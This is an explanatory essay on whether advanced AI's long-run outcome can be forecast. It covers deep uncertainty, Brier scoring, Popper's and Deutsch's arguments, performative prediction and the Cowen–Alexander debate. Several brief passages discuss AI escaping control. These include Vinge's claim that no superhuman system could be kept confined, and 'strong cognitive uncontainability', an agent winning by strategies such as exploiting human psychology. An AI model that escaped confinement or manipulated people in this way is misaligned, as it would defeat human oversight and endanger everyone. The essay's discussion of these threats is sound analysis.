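# Can anyone forecast where advanced AI leads, and how do its developers plan without knowing?

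## What is being forecast and what kind of uncertainty it involves

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) cover what AI systems will be able to do, when, and what sort of world will follow. AI researchers, economists, companies and professional forecasters make them, using methods that range from expert surveys to projections of computing power. Most of the public argument is about timelines, which are forecasts of when a stated AI capability will arrive. The destination is the lasting state of the world once AI's capabilities and their effects have largely settled, and someone can be badly wrong about it even if their timeline is right.

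People who have to act now need some view of both. Governments are deciding what to regulate and AI companies are deciding which safety problems to work on first, and neither can wait until all the evidence is in. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the US research organisation RAND, warned that the uncertainty may not resolve before consequential decisions have to be made. Some credible forecasters, including heads of leading AI companies, expected human-level AI within one to four years of the review, which Sarma and colleagues took as a reason for urgency. Moving early also carries a risk, since a policy designed for rapid progress may prove premature if progress slows. Either way, the choices may be hard to undo, since Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, expect today's policy decisions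 to shape outcomes for decades.

### From a laboratory result to a destination

Sarma and colleagues distinguish capability, deployment and transformation, which forecasters often treat as one. A capability exists once some AI system can do a given task, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people have built that capability into widely used products and ways of working. Transformation begins when AI measurably changes productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. Computer scientists mostly forecast capability, while economists mostly forecast transformation. So a researcher who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

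The length of the gaps is disputed. In US manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Software spreads faster. The chatbot ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own roll-out. But signing up for a chatbot takes much less work than reorganising a business around it.

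AI can also keep having new effects after its capabilities stop improving. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Work that only a few organisations can afford now would become cheap for almost everyone, even without a new breakthrough in the most advanced AI.

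Transformation in the sense above is only a beginning, and many different outcomes could follow it. RAND has published eight scenarios for the long-run geopolitical results of developing AGI. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, above all China. In "The New '90s", centralised development puts the United States well ahead, and in "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development after a large-scale AI malfunction. A planner who knew exactly when AGI would first be possible would still not know which scenario to expect, because the outcome depends on who builds the systems, who controls them and how other people respond. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study of long-term policy planning, treats it as a defining feature of the long term that people living in the future will make many of the decisions that shape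 it.

### AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI

Researchers don't agree on what counts as AGI. Sarma and colleagues define it as systems that can do most paid work, across many fields, at least as well as people, which is close to the definition in OpenAI's charter. Genewein and colleagues require the median person's level on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things, because the abilities of today's systems are so uneven. Other researchers require more, such as matching the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasts depend heavily on the wording. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor".

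Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people, and large organisations of people, across nearly all cognitive tasks, so a program that is unbeatable at only one game does not qualify. Genewein and colleagues compare it with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better than that group, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

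"Transformative AI" means any AI, whatever its form, whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Many forecasters define this in measurable terms, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. AI could in principle be transformative without being general, and AGI could exist for some time before becoming transformative.

An old argument connects AGI directly to superintelligence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Since these include designing machines, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Under exponential growth, a quantity doubles at fixed intervals, but if AI speeds up the research that improves AI, the intervals shrink.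 If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the intervals add up to two years, and mathematically the quantity becomes infinite at that point. Genewein and colleagues note that friction usually bends such curves into an S shape long before then, though for AI research nobody knows where the friction will begin.

Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that records superintelligence predictions, lists this forecast as failed. The failure is very weak evidence about his other claim, which concerned what would happen once such a machine existed.

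### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

How far anyone can forecast where advanced AI leads depends on the kind of ignorance involved. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" only for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past records. Fire insurance is Knight's everyday example. Nobody can say whether a particular house will burn, but an insurer covering thousands of houses knows fairly well how many will, and can charge accordingly. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where no such group exists because the situation is too nearly unique, as when someone opens a shop for a product that nobody has ever sold. She may have a shrewd opinion about whether the shop will make money, but she has no record of past cases to check it against.

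Knight thought that people who can't measure the odds still reason about them. They express their opinion as so many successes in so many trials and then act on it. He argued that for a single decision taken in isolation, it makes no practical difference whether the odds are measurable. The arrival of superintelligence is uncertain in Knight's sense because it will happen at most once, and there are no earlier arrivals to count. But anyone who has to act on the prospect will still have some odds in mind, even if they don't write them down.

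Lempert and colleagues work with a broader idea. Deep uncertainty, in their definition, is a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the right model of how the main forces at work relate to one another;
- the probabilities to attach to the key variables in that model;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

An eighteen-year-old choosing a profession faces all of these kinds of uncertainty. She does not know how the economy will change over forty years or how likely each possibility is, and she cannot be sure what she will want from her work at fifty. The shopkeeper faces less uncertainty because she knows how a shop makes money and what would count as success.

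Forecasting where AI leads looks much more like the choice of profession. Researchers have no agreed model, and they disagree about whether present methods will lead to AGI if developers only add computing power. They also have no settled account of how added computing power affects capabilities. The usual measure is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows about tenfold a year, through better hardware (1.5 times), rising investment (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times). They think AI capabilities might grow linearly in response, exponentially, or anywhere in between.

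The probabilities are hard to estimate because small errors compound. If effective compute grows tenfold a year for ten years, it increases by a factor of 10 billion. If the true rate is fivefold, the factor is about 10 million, a thousand times smaller. People may also judge the same outcome by different values. "The New '90s" might look good in Washington and bad in Beijing, and evidence would not settle the disagreement.

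Lempert and colleagues responded by asking which actions today are consistent with long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring. They looked for robust strategies, which do acceptably well across many plausible futures but may not be the best in any of them.

### How to score a forecast

Other people do assign probabilities to future events, and they need a way to check them. One test is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it should rain on about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper from the US Weather Bureau, Glenn Brier (1950) ran this check on 85 rain forecasts. Rain was more frequent when the stated probability was higher, but it rained only half the time when the forecast was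 80 percent or higher.

Brier also proposed a single number for the quality of a set of forecasts. In the modern form, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out, it is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (fₜ − oₜ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, fₜ is the probability stated for event t, and oₜ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question gets 0.25 each time. (Brier's own version adds up the errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the modern figure.)

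The errors are squared so that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. If an event has a true chance of 70 percent, a forecaster who states 0.7 can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Stating 0.5 gives a worse expected score of 0.25, and stating 1 gives 0.30. Brier wanted to reward honest forecasts because earlier scoring systems had tempted forecasters to misstate their beliefs to improve their scores.

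Good calibration is not enough to make a forecaster useful. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Forecasting a 30 percent chance of rain every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but it would not have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. It would have scored 0.42 on Brier's scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts, which partly distinguished the wet occasions from the dry ones, scored 0.19.

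Measuring a forecaster's accuracy requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, earned that record on short-range questions. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasting has no comparable set of forecasts. Forecasts of where advanced AI ultimately leads are even harder to assess because there will be only one outcome. Even once that outcome is known, it could not show whether a forecaster who gave it a 30 percent chance was well calibrated.

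### Four views of the destination

By December 2026 the question has become practical for AI developers. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI systems have constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow (a finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes problem), generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. The systems have also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted the patches. Many of the largest AI organisations now treat human-level AGI as a target for the next decade.

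People who agree on these facts still plan in very different ways. Some hold that the endpoint is unknowable. Others think the endpoint is predictable even though the path is not. A third group favors iterative deployment, in which a company releases successive AI systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. This method relies on continuity, the assumption that capability grows without large sudden jumps relative to the effort put in. A fourth group, the forecasters, thinks that probabilities can usefully describe the future of AI even when nobody can be sure of it.

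Much of the disagreement between the forecasters and those who call the destination unknowable is about how accurate long-range forecasts have been in the past. Developers who proceed step by step most need to know whether their method gives warning before a system arrives whose mistakes nobody can correct. If the forecasts fail, all three groups have to work out how to make decisions without a forecast they can trust.

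## The view that the long-run destination cannot be known

People who hold that nobody can know where advanced AI leads give several reasons, most of them older than the technology. Some point out that history depends on discoveries nobody has made yet. Others argue that people cannot foresee what minds smarter than their own will do, that forecasts change the events they describe, or that the effects of present actions fade and scatter until nobody can trace them. Several of these arguments leave room for rough or conditional forecasts, and one concerns people's influence on the future rather than their knowledge of it.

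### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* in 1957. By "historicism" he meant the belief that the main aim of the social sciences is to predict history, and that they can do so by finding the laws or trends beneath it. Marxism was one of his targets. For a time he had accepted its claim that socialism had to come, and he later called that belief a trap, because whoever held it seemed to have a duty to help the inevitable along. Vaden Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, quotes the argument against longtermism, the view that what people should do now depends mainly on effects in the very distant future. Popper's steps are these:

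1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history, meaning a social science that forecasts history as theoretical physics forecasts the planets.
5. So the historicists have set themselves an aim that they cannot reach.

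The first premise is hard to deny for AI, since AI research is itself a growth of knowledge, so the argument depends almost entirely on the second. Popper thought the second premise convincing in itself: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." Someone who could state next year's discovery in full would already have made it. He also published a formal proof in *The Open Universe*, crediting the technique to a personal communication from Alan Turing. A blog post, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes his summary that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, a machine that tried on Monday to predict the result it would reach on Friday would have to do all the work in between, and if it finished by Monday night, it would have reached the result on Monday instead. An outside observer with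 a faster machine might do better, but there is no such observer for humanity as a whole.

In *Against Bayesianism*, a podcast interview with Joe Walker, the physicist David Deutsch, a follower of Popper, illustrates this view with the history of energy. A forecaster in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and nobody knew that it could supply energy. Deutsch then supposes that someone had magically told her that nuclear power was coming. She might have reasoned that the world would need far less fossil fuel by the middle of the century and that carbon dioxide would not build up in the atmosphere. Even knowing the technology's timeline, she would have been wrong about where it led, because she could not have foreseen an environmental movement that stigmatised nuclear energy. Deutsch counts moral and political ideas as knowledge too,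 and he thinks they are just as hard to foresee as physics.

Deutsch calls a forecast a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if it claims to know what nobody can yet know. A good explanation, for him, is one that is hard to change while still accounting for the facts. Astronomers can predict the orbit of Mars if nothing intervenes. People might one day have the means and a motive to move the planet, but that would take such extreme changes in the human condition that the prediction remains reasonable. The atmosphere is different because people are already altering it. Deutsch accepts that forecasting was easier in most past societies, which hardly changed from one generation to the next. Someone living halfway through a 400-year empire could have predicted that her great-great-grandchildren would suffer from the same diseases she did. In a society that keeps creating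 knowledge, he thinks, the future is opaque for as long as the society survives.

The best reply starts from Popper's own concession that his argument still allows predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. An economist may not know whether a government will double a tax, but can still say what would happen if it did. The second premise also doesn't obviously rule out assigning probabilities. Someone about to toss a coin can say there is a 50 percent chance that in a minute she will know it landed heads. A follower of Popper may object that she is predicting only that she will know something, not what she will know. But she would expect to know the result whatever the odds were, so her 50 percent adds information.

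Deutsch denies that any good explanation can predict even the probability of an outcome that new knowledge will significantly affect, in a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* quoted on the personal website noah's notes. He told Walker that he accepts odds for a collision between Earth and an object from the asteroid belt, because they come from an explanation of how asteroids move. He does not accept the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

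Andrew Wiles's work on Fermat's Last Theorem gives Deutsch only limited support. On the morning of 19 September 1994, Wiles was close to giving up on a gap in his proof when he suddenly saw how to close it, though nobody alive was better placed to judge how near the solution was. But even a well-calibrated forecaster will see some breakthroughs happen that she thought unlikely, so one surprise does not show that her odds were worthless. Deutsch's own examples also suggest that the line he draws is less sharp than he wants it to be. He praised *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, which forecast the Soviet collapse, for explaining why the system could not last. By his reckoning, it was only five years out. New knowledge and beliefs among Soviet people surely affected the collapse. If a good explanation can still get that close, then new ideas do not make every large historical change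 unpredictable.

### Laws, trends and climate change

Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended long-range planning against Masrani with the example of climate change. How much harm warming will do by 2100 depends on batteries, carbon capture, geoengineering and international politics. These all depend on future knowledge, so Popper's argument implies that they are impossible to predict, yet few people conclude that governments should do nothing about the climate. Daniel thought AI safety was a harder problem of the same kind. Researchers could make conditional statements about AI too, such as when a given sum of money would buy as much computing power as a human brain if the price of computing kept falling at its usual rate.

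Masrani answered that climate forecasts are based on laws of physics, while AI forecasts are based on trends. Laws of physics hold everywhere and always, so astronomers can predict that Halley's Comet will return in mid-2061, but a trend can stop at any time. A child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two will not be fifty feet tall at fifty. In Masrani's view, *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth*, two famous books of environmental forecasts, went wrong by treating trends as laws. The prediction of famines in the 1970s, for example, depended on population growing exponentially without any technological or social progress to offset it.

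The distinction is sound, but climate change falls less neatly on one side of it than Masrani's argument requires. Physicists can estimate how much warming a given quantity of emissions will cause, but not how much people will emit, which depends on trends in technology, wealth and politics. A projection for 2100 therefore combines physical laws with guesses about people, and governments still find it useful. AI forecasters make similar guesses without comparable laws. They can work out how much computing power a trend would deliver by 2035, but they have nothing like the physics of the greenhouse effect to help them predict what a society with that much computing power would be like. Daniel is right that conditional forecasts of AI are possible, but for now they are much less informative than conditional forecasts of climate.

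Masrani was also incautious about AI. He gave "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction, yet many of the largest developers now plan for AGI within ten years. A trend may continue even though it could stop at any time. This matters for predicting when AGI will arrive, but Popper's argument is a stronger challenge to forecasts of what happens afterwards.

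### Minds smarter than the forecaster

Popper's argument would hold even if people remained the most intelligent beings on Earth. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought they would not, and that this made the future much harder to foresee. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) argued that animals adapt to new problems mostly at the speed of natural selection, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster by running through possibilities in their heads. Machines that did this faster still would leave the human past as far behind as humans left the other animals. Vinge called the arrival of such minds "the Singularity", a point at which "our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had noticed the difficulty early because they came up against "an opaque wall" when they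 tried to write specific stories about the future.

Speed alone would not be much of a barrier to forecasting. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a person's that runs faster, and doubted that a dog's mind run at high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years would reach any human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would be a different kind of mind, perhaps one that could copy parts of itself, merge with others and change its size to suit the problem. He thought that a world of such minds would not fit ordinary ideas of good and evil, which are based on separate, unchanging minds that communicate slowly. If so, people today may be unable to judge the destination even if someone could describe it to them. Lempert and colleagues would class this as deep uncertainty about how to value an outcome.

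Vinge argues that the long-run destination cannot be known because superhuman minds will direct events after the Singularity, and people cannot foresee what such minds will do. He said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, but his argument does not depend on those dates.

Whether this view holds depends on how much "cannot foresee" covers. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) collects several replies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected that economics could still partly predict how competing superintelligences would behave, and that a superintelligent civilisation would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that the values of whoever built the first superintelligence might largely determine what followed. Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics at least exclude some futures. These are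 real forecasts, but not very specific ones. For example, a civilisation could expand at half the speed of light whether life in it was good or terrible, and with or without human beings.

Vinge thought some things about the future could be predicted. He predicted that competition would defeat any ban on superhuman AI and that nobody would be able to keep such a system confined. He also thought people had some freedom to set the initial conditions, although he compared this to starting an avalanche, where it may not be clear which nudge is the right one. Anyone who sees a point in choosing the nudge must think some choices are more likely than others to end well.

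Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, tried to prove the narrower claim that no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. If someone could, he argued, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

The proof's middle step is weak. If a chess program makes no random choices, someone can predict its every move by running a second copy on her laptop, without playing chess any better herself. Yampolskiy might answer that she and her laptop together are as strong as the program, but then people with good enough tools may be able to predict superintelligent systems. Many single decisions are also easy to predict. A beginner can usually tell that a grandmaster is about to take an undefended queen. At most, the proof rules out an unaided person predicting every decision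 correctly.

Yampolskiy's stated conclusion is similarly modest. He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict a superintelligence's specific actions, even knowing its goals, but accepts that statistical predictions may still do better than chance. The developers of Deep Blue, the chess computer, could not have listed its moves in advance, but they knew that it would try to win. People who think AI's endpoint is predictable rely on this difference between predicting moves and predicting outcomes. Yampolskiy reports a similar result in physics, where Israeli and Goldenfeld found that researchers can predict the large-scale behaviour of some processes even though nobody can work out the details without running the process step by step.

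He also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, especially if they designed it with the proof in mind.

The strongest part of the case is that an advanced AI might use strategies nobody has thought of. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, use the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for an agent's ability to use facts people don't know to win in ways they would not recognise in advance as successful. A tenth-century commander could not have listed the ways a twentieth-century army might beat him, because he had no concept of radio or nerve gas. This worry applies more to some fields than others. Chemists understand their subject well enough to be confident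 that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Nobody understands human psychology nearly so well, and past methods of exploiting it have often come as a surprise. A forecast of where AI leads is therefore much less reliable if it depends on what a superintelligence could persuade people to do than if it depends on chemistry.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

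In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that any economic forecast with enough authority would change what people did, and so change the result (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). This reason for pessimism about forecasting doesn't depend on new discoveries or superior minds. For example, if a navigation service reports that a route is clear, drivers can make the forecast wrong by switching to that route and filling it up.

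Other forecasts come true because people act on them. Moore's law began as an observation about how fast the number of transistors on a chip was doubling. Sarma and colleagues describe how it then became a target. The Semiconductor Industry Association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies, investors and governments planned accordingly. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep pace. AI forecasts may have similar effects. A prediction that AGI is near attracts money and talent, which could make AGI arrive sooner, but the prediction could also alarm governments into slowing development.

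A forecaster who tries to allow for such reactions seems to face an infinite regress, because people react to each adjusted forecast and falsify it, so she has to adjust it again. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that this regress does not make correct public forecasts impossible, and they later described it in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965). Herbert Simon published a similar result in 1954 about election forecasts, which can lead voters to join the expected winner or rally behind the underdog.

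Their method was to treat the outcome as a function of the forecast. Suppose that when a trusted forecaster announces that AGI is x years away, investors react in such a way that it actually takes

R(x) = 5 + 0.5x years.

If she announces 4 years, it takes 7, and if she announces 20, it takes 15. Her forecast comes true only if x = 5 + 0.5x, so x must be 10. In this example the regress even leads to the right answer. If she started from 4 and corrected herself each time, she would announce 7, then 8.5, then 9.25, halving her error at every step.

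The general result requires only that the outcome has an upper and a lower limit and that the response is continuous, meaning a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof by drawing a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The response is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

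Governments may well respond to a public forecast in a way that makes it wrong. Suppose that a forecast of AGI in less than ten years would lead them to ban AGI research, delaying AGI until year 15, while a forecast of ten years or more would leave them unworried, and AGI would arrive in year 7. Then no public forecast could come true. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found, in a model of markets under uncertainty, that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

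A more recent paper, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), is much more favourable to the forecasters. It contains a proof that they can always predict social events accurately, with a manageable amount of computation, however their predictions influence the data. The proof uses a standard called outcome indistinguishability, under which forecasts are accurate if statistical tests cannot tell the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random using the forecast probabilities. Such tests need many outcomes, so they cannot be applied to a forecast of AI's destination, since there will be only one.

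Grunberg and Modigliani removed one reason for thinking a correct forecast impossible, but they did not supply a way of finding one. Suppose that near forecasts cause alarm and distant ones cause complacency, so that a forecast of x years leads AGI to arrive in R(x) = 20 − 1.5x years. A forecast of 8 years would come true. But a forecaster who announced 6 would see the arrival time change to 11, and if she then announced 11 it would change to 3.5, and after that to 14.75, moving further from 8 each time. To find the correct forecast she would have to know the formula, and she could not learn it by trial and error because AGI will arrive for the first time only once.

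A forecast can also come true without showing insight. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, in which a forecaster fits her predictions to the world as it is, from steering, in which her predictions push the world towards something easier to predict. A company that announces AGI for 2030 and then spends whatever it takes to meet the date would be steering. The theorem guarantees at least one self-confirming forecast, but there may be several. Suppose that if people generally expected AI to bring shared prosperity, their expectation would help to produce it, and that the same were true of an arms race. Either forecast would then be correct if people believed it, and the theorem does not help in choosing between them.

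### Influence that fades

Someone who cannot foresee the destination may still hope to affect it. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has modelled how long such an effect might last. Suppose that an action today makes the world better than it would otherwise have been, and that each year there is a constant chance r that some later event will cancel the difference. The probability that the effect survives for t years is then

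exp(−rt).

The effect's half-life, the time after which it has an even chance of having disappeared, is ln 2 divided by r, or about 0.693/r. That is about 69 years if r is 1 percent a year, and about 693 years if r is 0.1 percent. After 1,000 years, the effect has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving at the higher rate and a 37 percent chance at the lower one.

Nobody has measured r for human civilisation. If both of these rates are considered equally likely, the effect has about an 18 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, nearly all of it due to the lower rate. Uncertainty about r therefore leaves a substantial chance that present actions will matter for a very long time, whereas a high r would not.

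Tarsney used the model to test the case for longtermism. In one version, people eventually settle other star systems, so the value at stake grows with the cube of time, and in another they stay on Earth and civilisation stops growing. He found a robust case for concentrating on the far future if people maximise expected value (the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability) and are willing to rely on tiny probabilities of astronomical value. If they are unwilling to rely on such probabilities, the case is much less secure under some plausible assumptions about the world.

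Advanced AI may not leave r constant. Some people fear that it will allow a government or company to make its power permanent, and others hope that it will end the dangers that have destroyed past civilisations. Either development would lower r by making it harder for later events to undo the effects of earlier ones. If r stayed at 1 percent for 50 years and then fell to zero, the effect of an action today would have a 61 percent chance of lasting indefinitely. But people can't use the model to forecast whether AI will lower r, which is one of the things they want to know.

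Tarsney's formula gives some support to the claim that people cannot steer AI's long-run future, but little to the claim that they cannot know it. The formula fits two kinds of world equally well. In a turbulent world, later shocks overwhelm the effects of earlier actions, and the destination is as hard to foresee as it is to change. In a world where every path leads to the same place, the effects of present choices fade just as surely, but the destination is highly predictable.

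### Effects nobody can weigh and futures nobody has imagined

In a talk that Masrani quotes at length, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considered charities that hand out bed nets against malaria. Researchers can estimate how many deaths the nets prevent for a given sum. But preventing deaths also changes the size of future populations, which may affect economic growth, peace and the risk of human extinction, for better or worse. Greaves is fairly sure that these distant effects don't cancel out exactly and that they outweigh everything the charities measure, but she is "thoroughly clueless" about whether they are good or bad overall.

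She calls this complex cluelessness, and it is worse than ordinary ignorance of remote consequences. Either of two similar routes to work might eventually lead to disaster, but a commuter has no more reason to fear it on one than on the other, and can ignore it. With bed nets, there are specific reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Decisions about AI often seem to have the same problem. A technique that makes AI systems more reliable may prevent accidents, but it may also lead companies to hand over important work too soon. Someone would need to know how these effects compare over many decades to say whether the technique did good in the long run.

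Masrani thinks "cluelessness" is Greaves's grand name for "not being able to see into the future". He argues that a clinical trial tests a theory by trying to refute it, and that nobody should expect it to certify a treatment's consequences for all time. He is right about trials, but Greaves could agree and still have her problem, because she wants to know whether an action is good on the whole, and no trial will establish that. Greaves also tentatively holds that cluelessness is a reason in favour of longtermism, because the long-run effects of preventing human extinction are supposedly clearer than those of bed nets. Masrani has a better objection here, which is that he could find no argument for this that did not take longtermism for granted.

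Greaves knows which effects she cannot weigh, but there are other possibilities that nobody has thought of. Philosophers call this unawareness. In 1900, as noah's notes observes, people had not thought of nuclear power or the internet, so they assigned them no probability, high or low.

A forecaster can respond by adding an entry for "something else". She might base its probability on how often forecasters have missed important developments. Deciding what "something else" would be worth is harder. Suppose she can describe futures with a total probability of 80 percent, and a policy is worth 10 points on average across them. These futures contribute 0.8 × 10 = 8 points to its expected value. If the policy's average value in the other 20 percent could be anything from −100 to +100, those futures contribute between −20 and +20. The total then lies between −12 and +28, and she cannot say whether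 the policy is a good idea. She could assume that the policy's value averages zero across the unimagined futures, but then her answer would depend on a guess about futures she knows nothing about.

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, seems to have expected this difficulty. Walker describes Savage's distinction between small worlds, in which people can consider the possible outcomes before acting, and large worlds, in which they have to deal with problems as they arise. Savage thought that the usual method of assigning probabilities and maximising expected value made sense only in small worlds. A casino is a small world, while the economy and, even more so, the long-run future of AI are large ones. Forecasts about known possibilities can still be useful, just as population forecasts remained useful despite the invention of the internet. But a forecaster who has covered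 every outcome she can think of isn't justified in assuming that her list is complete.

### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that because nobody can foresee what AI will do, we should "take the plunge". Scott Alexander quotes the post, from Cowen's blog *Marginal Revolution*, at length in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Cowen wrote that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come, and that nobody is good at predicting even the medium-term results of such radical technologies. He considered extinction by AI a distant possibility, "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine", and thought that people who had argued themselves into fearing it were suffering from an illusion of predictability. Destruction is easy to describe, he argued, but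 it is hard to see in advance how a transformed world would work, so people who reason about the future from a blank slate become more pessimistic the longer they go on.

Alexander, who put the risk of human extinction from AI at 33 percent, accused Cowen of reasoning that because the situation is completely uncertain, everything will be fine. He could not find a strong version of the argument, so he tried several readings of it.

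Perhaps Cowen meant that new things have hardly ever threatened the whole of humanity. Alexander asked his readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Few people would be reassured that no alien starship has ever killed anyone. The historical rate also depends on which past events AI is compared with. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier one about a dozen times and wiped it out each time, which suggests a risk near 100 percent.

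Cowen may instead have meant that extinction is only one of many possible futures, so it deserves only a small probability. Alexander replied that by this reasoning, people could make the starship safer by thinking of additional harmless reasons for its visit. He also rejected the idea that a danger has no probability until someone proves it. He recalled that early in the coronavirus pandemic, before anyone had done a study, doctors reassured people that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between humans.

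This does answer Cowen's claim that extinction is a distant possibility that should not impress anyone very much. That claim gives extinction a low probability, but someone who thinks nobody can foresee the outcome has no more basis for a low number than for a high one. Cowen may have meant only that every detailed picture of the future is improbable, which is true. But extinction covers many detailed futures, so it can be likely even if each of them is improbable.

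Alexander passes over much of what Cowen wrote, and Cowen did not claim that AI would be fine. Cowen's remark that destruction is easier to describe is a claim about bias. If it is correct, people should discount long arguments for catastrophe, and perhaps also the estimates of those who have spent years constructing them, whatever the true probability. Alexander's starship example does not address this claim. To answer it, he would have needed evidence that people who think longer about AI risk do not simply drift towards pessimism, or that those who dismiss the risk have biases at least as large.

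Alexander's objection about counting futures also applies to his own rule for total ignorance. He holds that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. Under that rule, the statements that AI will cause human extinction, that it will bring lasting prosperity to everyone, and that it will leave the world much as it is would each get 50 percent. No two of them can be true together, so their probabilities should total at most 100 percent, but the rule makes them total 150. Alexander says that any number other than 50 percent needs a specific case behind it, but 50 percent needs one as well.

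Cowen's remaining claim is that we should go ahead without knowing. Unpredictability alone cannot support this, because the effects of holding back are equally unpredictable. The recommendation therefore depends on the historical claim that societies have generally done well by adopting radical technologies whose effects they could not foresee. Fire and the printing press are fair examples, and Alexander's comparison with successor species does not invalidate them. But even the worst accidents with those technologies left people alive to learn from them, and the people Cowen was criticising doubt that this will be true of AI.

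## The view that the endpoint is predictable even if the path is not

Some people think advanced AI will be like Deep Blue, whose developers could predict its aim but not its moves. In their view, nobody can say which company will build advanced AI first or what will go wrong on the way, but the result is clear. They disagree about what that result is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, expect an economy that no longer needs human labour and makes people much better off. Researchers at Google DeepMind have described a different kind of endpoint, a mathematical limit on how intelligent a machine can be.

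### Ice cubes and chess engines

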